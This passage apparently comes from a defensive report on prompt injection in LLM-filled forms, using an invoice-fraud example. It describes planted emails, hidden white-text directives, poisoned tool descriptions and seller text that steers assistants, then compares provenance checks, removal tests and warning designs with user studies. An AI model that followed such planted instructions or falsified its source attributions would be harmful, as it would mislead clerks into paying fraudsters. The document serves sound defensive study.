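Approval would work better there if the approver had to check the answer against something, such as the supplier's record, rather than just judge whether it sounded right. A developer should also use it sparingly. Seip and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who receive many requests begin to approve them without reading. A clerk who processes a hundred invoices a day would have to approve a hundred summaries, nearly all of them harmless.

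### The accounts-payable form, rewritten

Applied to the eight fields, these restrictions leave only one that displays text from the model:

| Field | New rule | What the clerk loses |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier_name` | Code looks for the name in the supplier records and displays the recorded name, or "No match" | New suppliers all appear as "No match" |
| `invoice_total` | Code checks the range and compares the total with the purchase order | Time spent on legitimate price changes |
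| `due_date` | Code compares the date with the agreed payment terms | Time spent on agreed exceptions |
| `category` | One of eight categories, as before | Nothing |
| `bank_details_changed` | "Yes" if the model reports a change, or if an account number in the email differs from the record | Time spent on false alarms |
| `recommended_action` | One of four sentences, which code can make more cautious | Advice tailored to an unusual invoice |
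| `contact_phone` | The model no longer returns it, and code displays the number on record | A supplier's genuine new number |
| `summary` | Free text, on a separate screen | The convenience of seeing everything at once |

To compare account numbers, the application needs an additional field in the schema for any account number in the email. It uses this field only for the comparison and does not display it.

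The fraudster's email from the first section would now produce this screen, in which 555-0187 is the supplier's real number:

| Invoice review | |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Tarn Valley Paper |
| Amount due | 4,820.00 (matches purchase order) |
| Due date | 6 November 2026 |
| Category | Office supplies |
| Bank details changed? | Yes, according to the email. Our records have not changed. |
| **Recommended action** | **Call the supplier on the number in our records before paying. Do not use a number from the email.** |
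| Contact on record | 555-0187 |

The clerk calls Tarn Valley Paper and learns that it has not changed banks. If the fraudster had instead persuaded the model to report no change, an account number in the email would still have triggered the alert. If the email had contained no account number, there would have been no alert, but the clerk would have had no new account to pay. The payment system should also take account numbers only from the supplier's record, so that a missed alert does not result in a payment to the fraudster.

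These rules create more work. Girrens and Wang tested a strict version, SPA, which blocks untrusted data from any action that requires trusted input. On AgentDojo, SPA reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. The accounts office can expect a smaller loss, because the clerk can still open the email and deal with exceptions. But if exceptions are common, the assistant saves little time.

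The summary has to stay free text because the developer cannot list everything a supplier might write. A supplier may explain that half the delivery arrived damaged, ask to be paid in instalments or dispute an earlier deduction. With an "other" category, the clerk would know that something was unusual but not what it was. The description of the goods on an invoice without a purchase order also has to stay free text, as do the name and address of a new supplier, which the company has to verify before it creates a record.

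The summary can still contain the fraudster's telephone number. Code can remove telephone numbers, links and account numbers, since the clerk has trusted versions elsewhere, but it cannot reliably remove a sentence such as "The supplier has asked you to reply to this email to confirm". Moving the summary away from "Recommended action" at least separates the sender's request from the company's advice, and a source label can show the clerk which email the summary came from.

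## How can an application tell where a field's content came from?

To label a summary with the email it came from, the accounts-payable application needs to know which email that was, but the model's answer does not normally include this. An example in Anthropic's guide to structured outputs extracts four values from an email: a man's name, his address, the product plan he wants and `true` for his request for a demonstration. None of these refers back to the email.

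*Provenance* is the record of which inputs supplied or influenced a field's content, and an application can build it in four ways. We can compare them using the `recommended_action` field, which held "Call 555-0142 to confirm the new bank details before paying" before the developer restricted it to four sentences. Suppose the model's input contained the fraudster's email (`doc_1`), an ordinary invoice from Holt Printing (`doc_2`) and the company's payment policy (`doc_3`), which requires staff to phone a supplier before paying into a new account.

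| Method | What the application does | Extra cost | Likely result for this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative tracking | Marks every field if any outside document was in the input | Almost none | `doc_1` or `doc_2` |
| Source named by the model | Asks for a document identifier with each field | A few tokens per field | `doc_1`, or by mistake `doc_3` |
| Quotation | Asks for supporting words and searches the document for them | About a sentence per field, and a text search | The fraudster's request, found in `doc_1` |
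| Removal test | Runs the model again without a document and compares the fields | One more run for each document | The field changes without `doc_1` |

### Conservative tracking

The application knows which texts it put into the prompt, so it can keep a record without asking the model anything. If the input consists of texts x₁ to xₙ, and L(x) is the set of outside documents that a text came from, then

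L(field) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ).

The application labels each field with every outside document in the input. Here all eight fields get the set {`doc_1`, `doc_2`}, which excludes the payment policy because the company wrote it. LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, applies the same principle to the values in a program.

Planted text cannot alter this record, because the model has no part in making it. The record is also complete if the developer has included every route by which outside text can arrive. Developers can easily overlook some routes, such as a saved memory or a supplier record that staff once updated from an email.

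The method marks too much. It gives the fraudster's recommendation the same mark as Holt Printing's due date, and with ten emails in the input, every field has ten possible sources. The developer can give the model one email at a time, so that each field has only one possible source. That takes more calls, but it reliably identifies the document, though not the author, since an email can contain an older message from somebody else.

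### Asking the model to name its source

A developer can instead number the documents and have the model return the number of the source document with each field. If the schema lists the permitted numbers, the model has to choose one of them, but it may choose the wrong one.

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested how well models identify the sentences that contributed to their answers. A model received a question, its answer and the document with numbered sentences, and had to list the contributing sentences. The researchers then asked the question again with only those sentences as input, and called the list verifiable if the new answer was the same or equivalent. The test used five collections of 500 questions each, on scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical research.

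| Model | Verifiable lists, average | Range over the five collections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 65% to 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 59% to 71% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 53% | 37% to 68% |

Lin and colleagues say that roughly half of the provenance models generate cannot be verified. That is about right for Gemini 2 Flash, but the average for the three models is a little over a third. All three are now old, and newer models may do better.

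*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with a stricter measure. For each sentence of an answer, the model had to name the document and the sentence that supported it, and state whether it had quoted that sentence, condensed it or drawn an inference from it. A reference counted as correct only if all three parts matched annotations that experts had checked. The researchers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's references that were correct with the share of the correct references that it found.

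| Model | Answers in the required format | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.85% | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42.9 |
| GenProve, trained for this task | 99.85% | 51.2 |

Again, the form was nearly perfect but the content was poor. The measure is harsh because a model got no credit for finding the right sentence if it mislabeled a summary as an inference. GenProve's score rose to 92.4 when it only had to identify the right document. That is encouraging for source labels, which may only need to name the email, but the researchers do not give the equivalent figure for GPT-5 or Gemini.

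Models were best at identifying the source of quotations and much worse with inferences. An honest recommendation is often inferred from an invoice and the company's rules. The fraudster's sentence is nearly a quotation, so the model may attribute it more accurately.

Neither study included planted text. An attacker can try to control the attribution too, and Khodayari and Acharya found hundreds of instances of web text instructing models to cite a particular source. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reject self-explanation as a defence in *AttriGuard* because a model already following an attacker's instruction can also produce a false justification for it. An innocent mistake by the model could be just as harmful. The payment policy does require staff to telephone suppliers, so the model might name `doc_3` as the source, and the clerk would see the fraudster's number labelled as company policy.

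### Finding a quotation in the document

If the model also has to copy the words that support a field, ordinary code can check whether they exist. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, uses this method in CAMS, a system that summarises several news articles about the same event. For each claim, the model returns the claim itself, a word-for-word quotation and a document identifier. It does not return the quotation's position, because models often miscount positions. Code finds the position in these steps:

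1. It searches the named document for the exact quotation.
2. If that fails, it ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and looks for the most similar passage.
3. It accepts that passage if the similarity is at least 0.85, and otherwise discards the claim.
4. It converts the passage's position into a range of tokens and stores the range with the claim.

Guan measured the results on 1,000 groups of articles, using Claude Opus 4.8:

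| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Exact quotation found | 88% |
| Similar passage found | 9% |
| Nothing found, claim discarded | 3% |
| Matched the wrong occurrence of the words | 4% |
| Quotation supported the claim | 90% |

The last figure comes from a smaller sample of 300 claims. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, code could locate only about 90% of the quotations, compared with 97% for Claude.

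CAMS costs about eight times as much as having a model write a summary directly, mainly because it first extracts claims from every article. An eight-field form needs only a quotation for each field, so it can skip that step, and the search costs almost nothing.

A matcher designed for news can be too lenient for invoices. CAMS uses a measure of similarity that counts how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one string into the other:

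similarity = 1 − (characters inserted or deleted) ÷ (combined length of the two strings).

Suppose the model copies the fraudster's 60-character sentence but writes 555-0187 instead of 555-0142. Changing two digits takes two deletions and two insertions, so the similarity is 1 − 4/120, or about 0.97. The matcher would accept a quotation with the wrong telephone number. For a field that contains numbers, the application should require every digit to match.

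Matching the wrong occurrence is also more serious in email than in news, because the same words can appear in a new message and in an older one by someone else quoted below it. The application should record every match instead of assuming the first is correct.

### Citations in Anthropic's interface

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a built-in feature that locates sources. The developer sends the documents as separate items and turns citations on for all of them. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, the smallest units the model can cite. The answer arrives in pieces, each of which can carry citations with the cited passage, the document's number and a location. The model writes only a compact reference, which the service expands into the passage and location, so the developer does not pay for the passage as output.

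The feature can cite only text, so it can't cite a scanned invoice that has no extractable text. For a PDF, it gives page numbers rather than exact positions. Documents are numbered from 0 and pages from 1, so a programming mistake can easily point the clerk to the wrong document.

Citations also conflict with structured output. A request that combines them with a JSON schema fails, because citations divide the answer into pieces with references attached, while the schema feature returns a single block of JSON. Asking for JSON in the prompt instead, such as "return only a JSON object", does not cause an error, but the answer may contain few citations or none.

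Anthropic's documented alternative is to ask for one line per field, in the form "field: value", with a citation for each line. The application then has to build the structured data itself:

1. It joins the pieces of the answer in order and starts a new line at each line break.
2. It attaches a piece's citations to every line that contains part of that piece.
3. It splits each line at the first colon into a name and a value, and skips lines that have no colon or an unknown name.
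4. It checks that every field has a value and at least one citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither.

The line format gives up some of the protection that a schema provides. In JSON, a line break inside a string has to be escaped, so it cannot start a new field. In the line format, if the model copies several lines from an email into `summary` and one of them begins with "contact_phone:", the parser will read that line as a separate field. The application should reject an answer in which the same field appears twice. It also has to check dates, numbers and categories itself.

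### A schema with a source for each field

A developer who wants to keep the schema can leave the citations feature off and have the model return a quotation as part of the JSON, as Guan does. This needs only strings and lists of permitted values, which both OpenAI and Anthropic support. For `recommended_action`, the schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recommended_action": {
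      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "document_id": {
          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["doc_1", "doc_2", "doc_3", "none"]
        },
        "quotation": { "type": "string" },
        "value": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["document_id", "quotation", "value"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  "required": ["recommended_action"],
  "additionalProperties": false
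}
```

The other fields would have the same three parts. The identifiers stay the same across requests, so the provider can reuse the compiled grammar. The model can output "none" if it had no source.

The quotation comes before the value so that the model can select its evidence before it writes the recommendation. The benefit may be small. In one of Guan's comparisons, citation precision was 84% when the system selected the evidence first and 79% when it added citations afterwards. The advantage in coverage was clearer, since adding citations afterwards left 11% of sentences without one.

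The application should then make five checks:

1. The identifier belongs to a document that the application sent in this request.
2. The quotation is long enough to identify a passage, since a word like "paying" could be found in almost any invoice.
3. The quotation appears in the named document, with every digit unchanged.
4. Any telephone number, account number, amount or link in the value also appears in the quotation.
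5. A person who opens the document can see the quoted passage.

The schema cannot make these checks, because the grammar that enforces it does not contain the emails and so accepts any string as a quotation, including one the model invented. The model also cannot be relied on to check its own sources, since the planted text that influenced the recommendation may have influenced the identifier and the quotation. If a check fails, the application should treat the source as unknown, even if the quotation appears in a different document.

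The fourth check catches the error in which the model names the payment policy as the source. A quotation from the policy's sentence about telephoning suppliers would pass the third check, but that sentence does not contain 555-0142. In that case the advice came from the policy and the number from the email, and the schema allows only one source. The developer could allow a list of sources, but the list might be incomplete. For statements supported by at least two articles, CAMS found 64% of the sources, and the best competing system found 38%.

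The fifth check catches instructions that the fraudster hid in white text. The model might quote one accurately, and code would find the quote in the extracted text, but the clerk would not see it in the email. The application can treat this mismatch as a strong sign of an attack.

The application should label an email's content with the sender's address and the date from its own mail records. It should not use the subject line, because the sender wrote it. Anthropic's citations return whatever title the developer gave the document, so if the developer used the subject line, a fraudster could choose a subject such as "Accounts department policy" and have it appear as the source.

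### What a located quotation shows

Suppose the fraudster sent a visible notice instead of a hidden directive. The model might return this:

```json
{
  "recommended_action": {
    "document_id": "doc_1",
    "quotation": "Please call 555-0142 to confirm our new bank details before paying.",
    "value": "Call 555-0142 to confirm the new bank details before paying."
  }
}
```

This passes all five checks because the email contains the sentence, the clerk can see it there, and the telephone number matches. The checks prove only that the words are in the document.

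Finding a quotation in the source does not prove that the field follows from it. Guan separates provenance, which the program can guarantee by discarding anything it cannot locate, from faithfulness, which it can only encourage. In the sample of 300 claims, one in ten did not follow from its own quotation. In another measurement, the model made errors in 12% of cases where it had to make a claim understandable on its own, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name. Similarly, in the original invoice review, the email refers to "our" bank details, but the model wrote in its summary, "The supplier's bank details have changed." The model thereby accepted the fraudster's claim to be the supplier, although the quotation supports only that the sender made this claim.

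A second model can compare each field with its quotation. In CAMS, checking and repairing sentences this way raised the share of claims that human judges considered fully supported from 83% to 89%. This check would probably catch a recommendation that is not in the email, but it would accept the fraudster's request for the call, because that request is in the email.

A quotation also does not prove that the words are true. Guan notes that attribution shows only that the provided documents support a claim, and those documents may be unreliable. The fraudster wrote the document and can make its wording fit the field exactly, while an honest recommendation that combines an invoice with a company rule may have no single sentence to quote. An application that trusted fields with close quotations and doubted the rest would therefore tend to favour the fraudster. The company has to decide separately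 whether a source has the authority to set a field.

A quotation still helps someone who checks it, because it shows that the request came from the sender, which the field alone leaves out. Guan's paid annotators took an average of 9 seconds to judge a claim against the short passages from CAMS, compared with 31 seconds when a system cited longer passages. They were told to check every claim, which a busy clerk may not do.

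### Removing a document and running the model again

A removal test does not depend on the model's account of its sources. The application runs the model on the full set of documents D, then removes one document d and runs it again. If f(D) is the value of a field, the document made a difference when

f(D) ≠ f(D without d).

The recommendation for Tarn Valley Paper disappears or changes when the application removes the fraudster's email (`doc_1`), but stays the same when it removes Holt Printing's invoice. The test therefore points to `doc_1` even if the model credited the payment policy. It can also reveal when one supplier's email supplies a false number for another. If Holt Printing's contact number disappears when the application removes the fraudster's email, the number came from that email.

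Testing every document takes a lot of computation. For ten emails, the application needs ten more runs with nine emails each. The model processes 90 emails in these runs, about nine times the input of the original request, before counting output.

The result can also mislead. If the fraudster sends the same notice twice, the model can take the number from either copy, so removing one doesn't change the field. Fields can change by chance, too. Lin and colleagues ran the same requests 50 times at the most predictable output setting, and the exact wording still varied in about 1% to 7% of runs. An application can compare telephone numbers directly, but it may need another model to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the researchers' tests, models judged this correctly about 94% of the time.

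When there is only one email, removing it leaves nothing to review, so the application has to remove parts of it instead. Doing this one sentence at a time can be very slow. Lin and colleagues report that on papers of about 9,000 tokens, it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. Their system, BLIP, looks for a small set of sentences that is sufficient to reproduce the answer:

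1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer.
2. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives an equivalent answer. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a search that repeatedly halves the range.
3. It removes sentences from the selected blocks, doubling the number it tries to remove after each success and returning to one after a failure.
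4. It repeats the third step until removing any single remaining sentence would change the answer.

On the five collections, BLIP narrowed the text to 3% to 11% of its original length. The search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question and took about 4 to 10 seconds. Because BLIP looks for sentences that are sufficient, it can still find one copy of the fraudster's notice when there are two.

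These results are relevant to a displayed field because they concern answers in text, but the documents contained no attacks. Sentences that reproduce an answer also may not justify it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a paper was published, for which BLIP might select an entry in its reference list that happens to contain the same year. For the fraudster's email, BLIP would probably select the request to call 555-0142, which would help an investigator but would not show that the request was false.

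### Weakening a document instead of removing it

Removal tests also react to honest information. If the application removes the sentence containing an invoice's due date, `due_date` will change, even though the supplier did nothing wrong. He and colleagues designed AttriGuard to distinguish a document that provides facts from one that directs what a model does. When an agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard does the following:

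1. It rewrites the outside documents to weaken their commands while keeping their facts. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent", and tones down reasons that make an action seem necessary.
2. It runs the agent again with the rewritten documents but the same earlier actions, so that a difference is more likely to come from the rewriting.
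3. It checks whether the agent proposes the same tool with the same details. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.
4. It blocks the call if it does not survive this comparison.

He and colleagues define the influence of the documents on a tool call c as

log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability of the call with the original documents and p₀(c) is its probability if they could supply facts but not steer the agent. Commercial interfaces don't reveal these probabilities for whole tool calls, so AttriGuard checks whether the call survives instead.

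In tests with four models, none of the fixed attacks succeeded. The agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other leading defences.

These results concern only tool calls. He and colleagues exclude attacks that only change text, such as making a model write a biased review. If the agent proposes no tool call, AttriGuard returns its answer without any comparison, so it would never check the accounts-payable form. The researchers also exclude tasks in which the user lets an outside document fully determine an action or an important detail, which is much like the original form's instruction to take `contact_phone` from the email.

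A developer could apply the same comparison to fields. If a hidden directive told the model what to recommend, rewriting the directive as a description might remove its effect and change the recommendation. If the email contained only a false notice, the model might report the same number from both versions, so the comparison would miss a copied instruction. He and colleagues did not test either case.

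Because of the cost of removal tests, an accounts office with thousands of emails would probably track sources and check quotations for every form, but run removal tests only when a check failed or staff suspected fraud. The application has to keep the original documents, the full prompt and the exact version of the model so that these tests can be run later. If the provider has since replaced the model, a different recommendation could be due to the new model rather than the removed email.

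## How do readers respond to generated fields, source labels and warnings?

Suppose the accounts-payable application recommends calling 555-0142, traces that recommendation to the fraudster's email and displays the sender's address beside it. The label helps only if the clerk notices it, understands why it matters and calls a different number. Most relevant experiments measure what people notice or how much they trust an answer, and few record what people do next.

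### What the form removes

Training against phishing teaches people to examine the email itself. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), for example, 30 participants learned nine signs of a phishing email before they sorted a set of messages. The original accounts-payable form would have hidden or changed nearly all of these signs:

| Sign in the email | What the clerk sees on the form |
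|---|---|
| The sender's address does not match the signature or links | The supplier's name, without an address |
| A generic greeting, or nothing specific to the recipient | No greeting |
| A misspelled web address, or HTTP instead of HTTPS | No link, unless the model copies it |
| An attachment of a suspicious type | No attachment |
| Grammatical errors | The model's own wording |
| Urgent or threatening language | A shorter version, or none |
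| A request for personal information | The request, worded as the application's advice |

The sender's address is probably the most serious loss. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a survey in which people looked at one phishing email and said how likely they were to respond. Those who paid attention to its source and grammar were less susceptible, while those who paid attention to its subject line and signs of urgency were more susceptible. People who received a lot of email, as accounts clerks often do, were also more susceptible. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 phishing emails written by a language model. The more credible the sender seemed, the less suspicious participants were (rank correlation −0.44, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Both results are correlations, so they do not show how many more people would be deceived if the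 address were missing.

Losing odd grammar as a warning sign may matter less, because fraudsters can use language models too. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* rated the model-written emails 4.17 for realism on average, compared with 3.77 for the other emails in the study.

The form also omits the text around a request. The fraudster might claim that the supplier's usual telephone line is out of order this week. A clerk who read that excuse might wonder about it, but the form shows only the new number.

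### What the display adds

The form puts the product's name and a bold heading above the fraudster's sentence. If the developer added a button such as "Mark as done", the call would look even more like a normal step in the clerk's work.

Permiso, a security company, planted text in emails that made Microsoft's Copilot display false security alerts in its summaries. Copilot's behaviour depended on whether the user asked for the summary in Outlook, the Copilot pane or Teams. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Permiso's Andi Ahmeti, who was struck less by the fact that Copilot followed the planted instructions than by how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's interface. Permiso attributes this to users regarding an assistant's output as "system-generated". That is plausible, but it is a researcher's judgement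 rather than a measurement of how users reacted.

There is some indirect evidence that readers may trust injected text when it appears in a generated field. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) found that signs of authority and urgency in an email made people more susceptible to phishing. A heading in the company's own software could have a similar effect. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason, which is that people who have given an assistant a task ask whether it is done instead of whether it is safe, as they would with an unexpected email.

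A direct test would show two groups of clerks the same request to call 555-0142, either in the email or under "Recommended action", and count how many in each group called. Two recent experiments come close. Li and colleagues tested real people but did not compare the assistant with the original document. A study of product recommendations measured the decisions of simulated people.

### Planted text that reaches people through an assistant

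Li and colleagues recruited 303 people for what looked like ordinary office work. The procedure had three parts:

1. Participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and watched a tutorial that encouraged them to concentrate on the task.
2. They completed three tasks out of nine, each with an assistant that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the assistant's ranking of job candidates. In another, a poisoned tool description made the assistant inflate the price of a competitor's travel option.
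3. They answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the assistant's output. "Yes" and "unsure" both counted as noticing.

Among participants who saw only a one-time notice at the start, the rate of noticing an attack was 8.6%, and the rate of correctly describing it was 2.7%. The paper reports the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks. If the three groups' rates were shares of participants, about 43 people would have noticed an attack, but the paper reports 85.

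Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said that they often checked AI output. These participants noticed attacks about as often as the rest (8.26% and 8.22%). One participant described checking the first few things and trusting the assistant if they matched. That habit would be dangerous in the accounts office. The amount, due date and category on the fraudulent form are all correct, so a clerk who compared them with the invoice would find no error and might then trust the telephone number.

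Knowledge of computers did not seem to help either. Technical professionals noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants (6.8% versus 9.6%), although Li and colleagues do not report a significance test for the difference. They leave open whether experts in fields such as finance would do better.

The study found that people can use a compromised assistant and report nothing odd. This doesn't establish how many would follow a planted recommendation, since someone who notices nothing may still choose something else. Every task also contained an attack, so it is unclear how many people would have reported something questionable about an uncompromised assistant.

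Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, measured the final decision instead. A seller planted instructions in its product description, which an assistant based on GPT-5 read before advising a user. Because the seller knew nothing about the user, the instructions told the assistant to keep the product at the centre of its advice, look for supporting reasons in the user's own information, and offer to help with the next step.

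The researchers tested 144 decisions in each of three environments, with six language models playing the user. Compared with a neutral description, the planted text raised the rate at which these simulated users chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points, respectively. The product always met the user's core requirements, but in a third of the cases it was worse than its rivals on quality and cost. Matching the product correctly to the user's needs mattered more than adding detail to the proposal.

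The users were models, so these figures do not estimate how people would behave. The method does show that an assistant can add details to a fraudster's message that the fraudster does not know. If the accounts-payable assistant could read purchase orders, for example, planted text might lead it to connect the request for a call with a real delivery due on Friday.

### Citations and trust

A source label resembles a citation, and people may trust an answer more just because it has a citation. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those shown citations got web pages relevant to the answer, and others got random pages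 taken from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed the web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The difference between no citations and one citation was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. The analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so it probably overstates the certainty of these results.

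The evidence that even random citations raise trust is weaker than Ding and colleagues suggest in their abstract. In their statistical model, having a citation added 0.394 points on a ten-point scale, but a random citation took away 0.268, leaving a gain of about 0.13. They did not report testing whether this gain differs from zero. They did compare answers whose random citations participants had checked with answers that had no citations, and found no significant difference (7.55 and 7.73).

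Participants checked a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the address. They did this in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had a citation (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. The share who would have opened and read the page can be no higher. People who checked gave lower ratings. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or seeing the address may have caused them.

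Readers rarely follow the citations in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the usual results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits and in 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The comparison is observational, and Google may show overviews for questions that need less further reading.

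These results suggest that a small number or icon would be a poor source label for the accounts office. Most clerks would not open it, and it might make the recommendation look better supported. A label that displays the sender's full address needs no click, but the studies did not test one. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAQuer* that citations usually cover a whole sentence, so someone who wants to check a single fact has to read everything cited for that sentence. A label for the telephone number alone would be quicker to check than one for the entire summary.

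### More detailed provenance: PaperTrail

If readers ignore a simple citation, a developer might show them exactly which words in the source support each claim. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built such a display and tested it with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written. The first draft compared four papers on the exploration of Mars, and the second defended one of those papers against criticism. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers while they worked.

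Everyone used two interfaces, one for each draft, in an order that varied between participants:

- **Ordinary citations:** Clicking on a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer displayed the matching words from the paper.
- **PaperTrail:** The program divided both the answer and the papers into separate claims. It showed which claims in the answer had support, which had none, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer had left out.

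The researchers asked about trust and measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words inserted, deleted or replaced) ÷ (words in the longer version).

They removed common words such as "the" before counting. A value of 1 means that the participant changed nothing of substance.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
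| Reliance on the draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail made participants trust the model less, but they did not edit its drafts more. With ordinary citations, participants who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but this relationship almost disappeared with PaperTrail (0.06).

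Time pressure is one likely reason. The researchers suggested about twenty minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half the participants mentioned time pressure. One said the limit made them depend on the AI more. A clerk processing a hundred invoices has less time for each than these participants had for a draft. Some participants also found the display cluttered on a laptop.

A study of 26 people can miss a moderate change in behaviour, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the edits. A participant who corrected one serious error would still have a reliance score close to 1. Similarly, a clerk who replaced only the fraudster's telephone number would barely change the form but would avoid the fraud. The study also had no group without citations, so it compares two ways of showing sources but does not show whether sources are useful.

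Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (separate from the work on trust boundaries). Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong, while sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers. People can easily verify a telephone number if the correct one is on the same screen.

### Notices, labels, warnings and pauses

An application can alert the clerk in four ways. It can display a general notice that AI makes mistakes, put a source label on one field, warn against a particular act, or make the clerk stop and respond before continuing. Researchers have measured some of their effects:

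| Display | Example for the clerk | What researchers measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Noticing in 8.6% of tasks when it appeared once | Whether it is better than no notice |
| Source label on one field | "From an email sent by billing@tarn-valley.example" | Citations raised trust, and readers checked few of them | Whether a visible address makes the clerk more careful |
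| Warning that names the risky act | "Do not call a number from this email." | Nothing that separates its wording from other features | Whether it works better than a general notice |
| Forced pause | A message that the clerk must acknowledge | Noticing in 25.0% of tasks | Whether the clerk then calls a different number |

The rates in the first and last rows come from Li and colleagues, who assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

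- A one-time notice appeared at the start. Only 24% of participants in this group said that they had noticed it.
- A reminder with an icon accompanied every reply from the assistant. Participants noticed a problem in 20.0% of tasks.
- An alert interrupted the work when the assistant produced suspicious output, and the participant had to acknowledge it before continuing. This produced the 25.0%.

More frequent and more intrusive messages seem to have helped, but the study cannot isolate the effect of interruption. The alert appeared next to the suspicious output, so it also showed participants where to look. Some may have reported something questionable because the alert described it that way. The difference in results between the reminder and the alert is small enough to be due to chance. The paper's text also describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables list 183 with the one-time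 notice and 60 in each of the other groups. If the researchers recruited the larger group separately, other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

The alert worked much better in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticing with the one-time notice | Noticing with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
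| Travel booking | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Participants could quickly see that a cover letter was poor, but had to compare several details to find a false travel price. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers arrived at it afterwards and the groups were small. If the group sizes in the tables are right, about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people.

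This is the best available support for a warning like the one on the rewritten form, which names an act and offers an alternative. With that warning, the clerk only has to read the number on record, whereas a general notice leaves the clerk to work out what to check and how. But no group in the experiment saw the same warning both with and without an alternative.

Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often said they trusted the assistant more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said the alert improved their "overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attack also rated the system's pleasantness higher (4.59) than people who noticed the attack (3.96). The researchers take the high ratings as a sign that users value interruptions. A more worrying explanation is that the alert convinced some users that the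 system was protecting them.

Evidence on general notices is mixed. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson found that simple disclaimers can be effective if they stay on the screen. This agrees with the higher rate for Li and colleagues' constant reminder. The one-time notice may also have had some effect, but the experiment had no group without a warning for comparison.

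A source label may need more than good placement. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) cites a paper on email programs by Becker and others which, according to its title, found that presenting suspicious details in the header does not improve phishing detection. The sender's address on the form would be such a detail. A clerk who sees `billing@tarn-valley.example` has to remember that the real address has no hyphen. With the message "This address is not in our supplier records", the clerk would not have to make that comparison.

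### What happens when warnings repeat

Habituation means that people respond less to a message the more often they see it. Li and colleagues designed their alerts partly in response to earlier research on computer security in general, in which users disregarded static notices because of warning fatigue. Li and colleagues did not measure habituation themselves, because each participant did only three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

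Ding and colleagues expected a related decline, with people checking fewer citations over the ten questions, but found no clear change in either direction. Participants who checked a random citation, and so found an irrelevant source, did not trust later answers less. Ten questions are too few to show how a clerk's checking changes over months of processing invoices.

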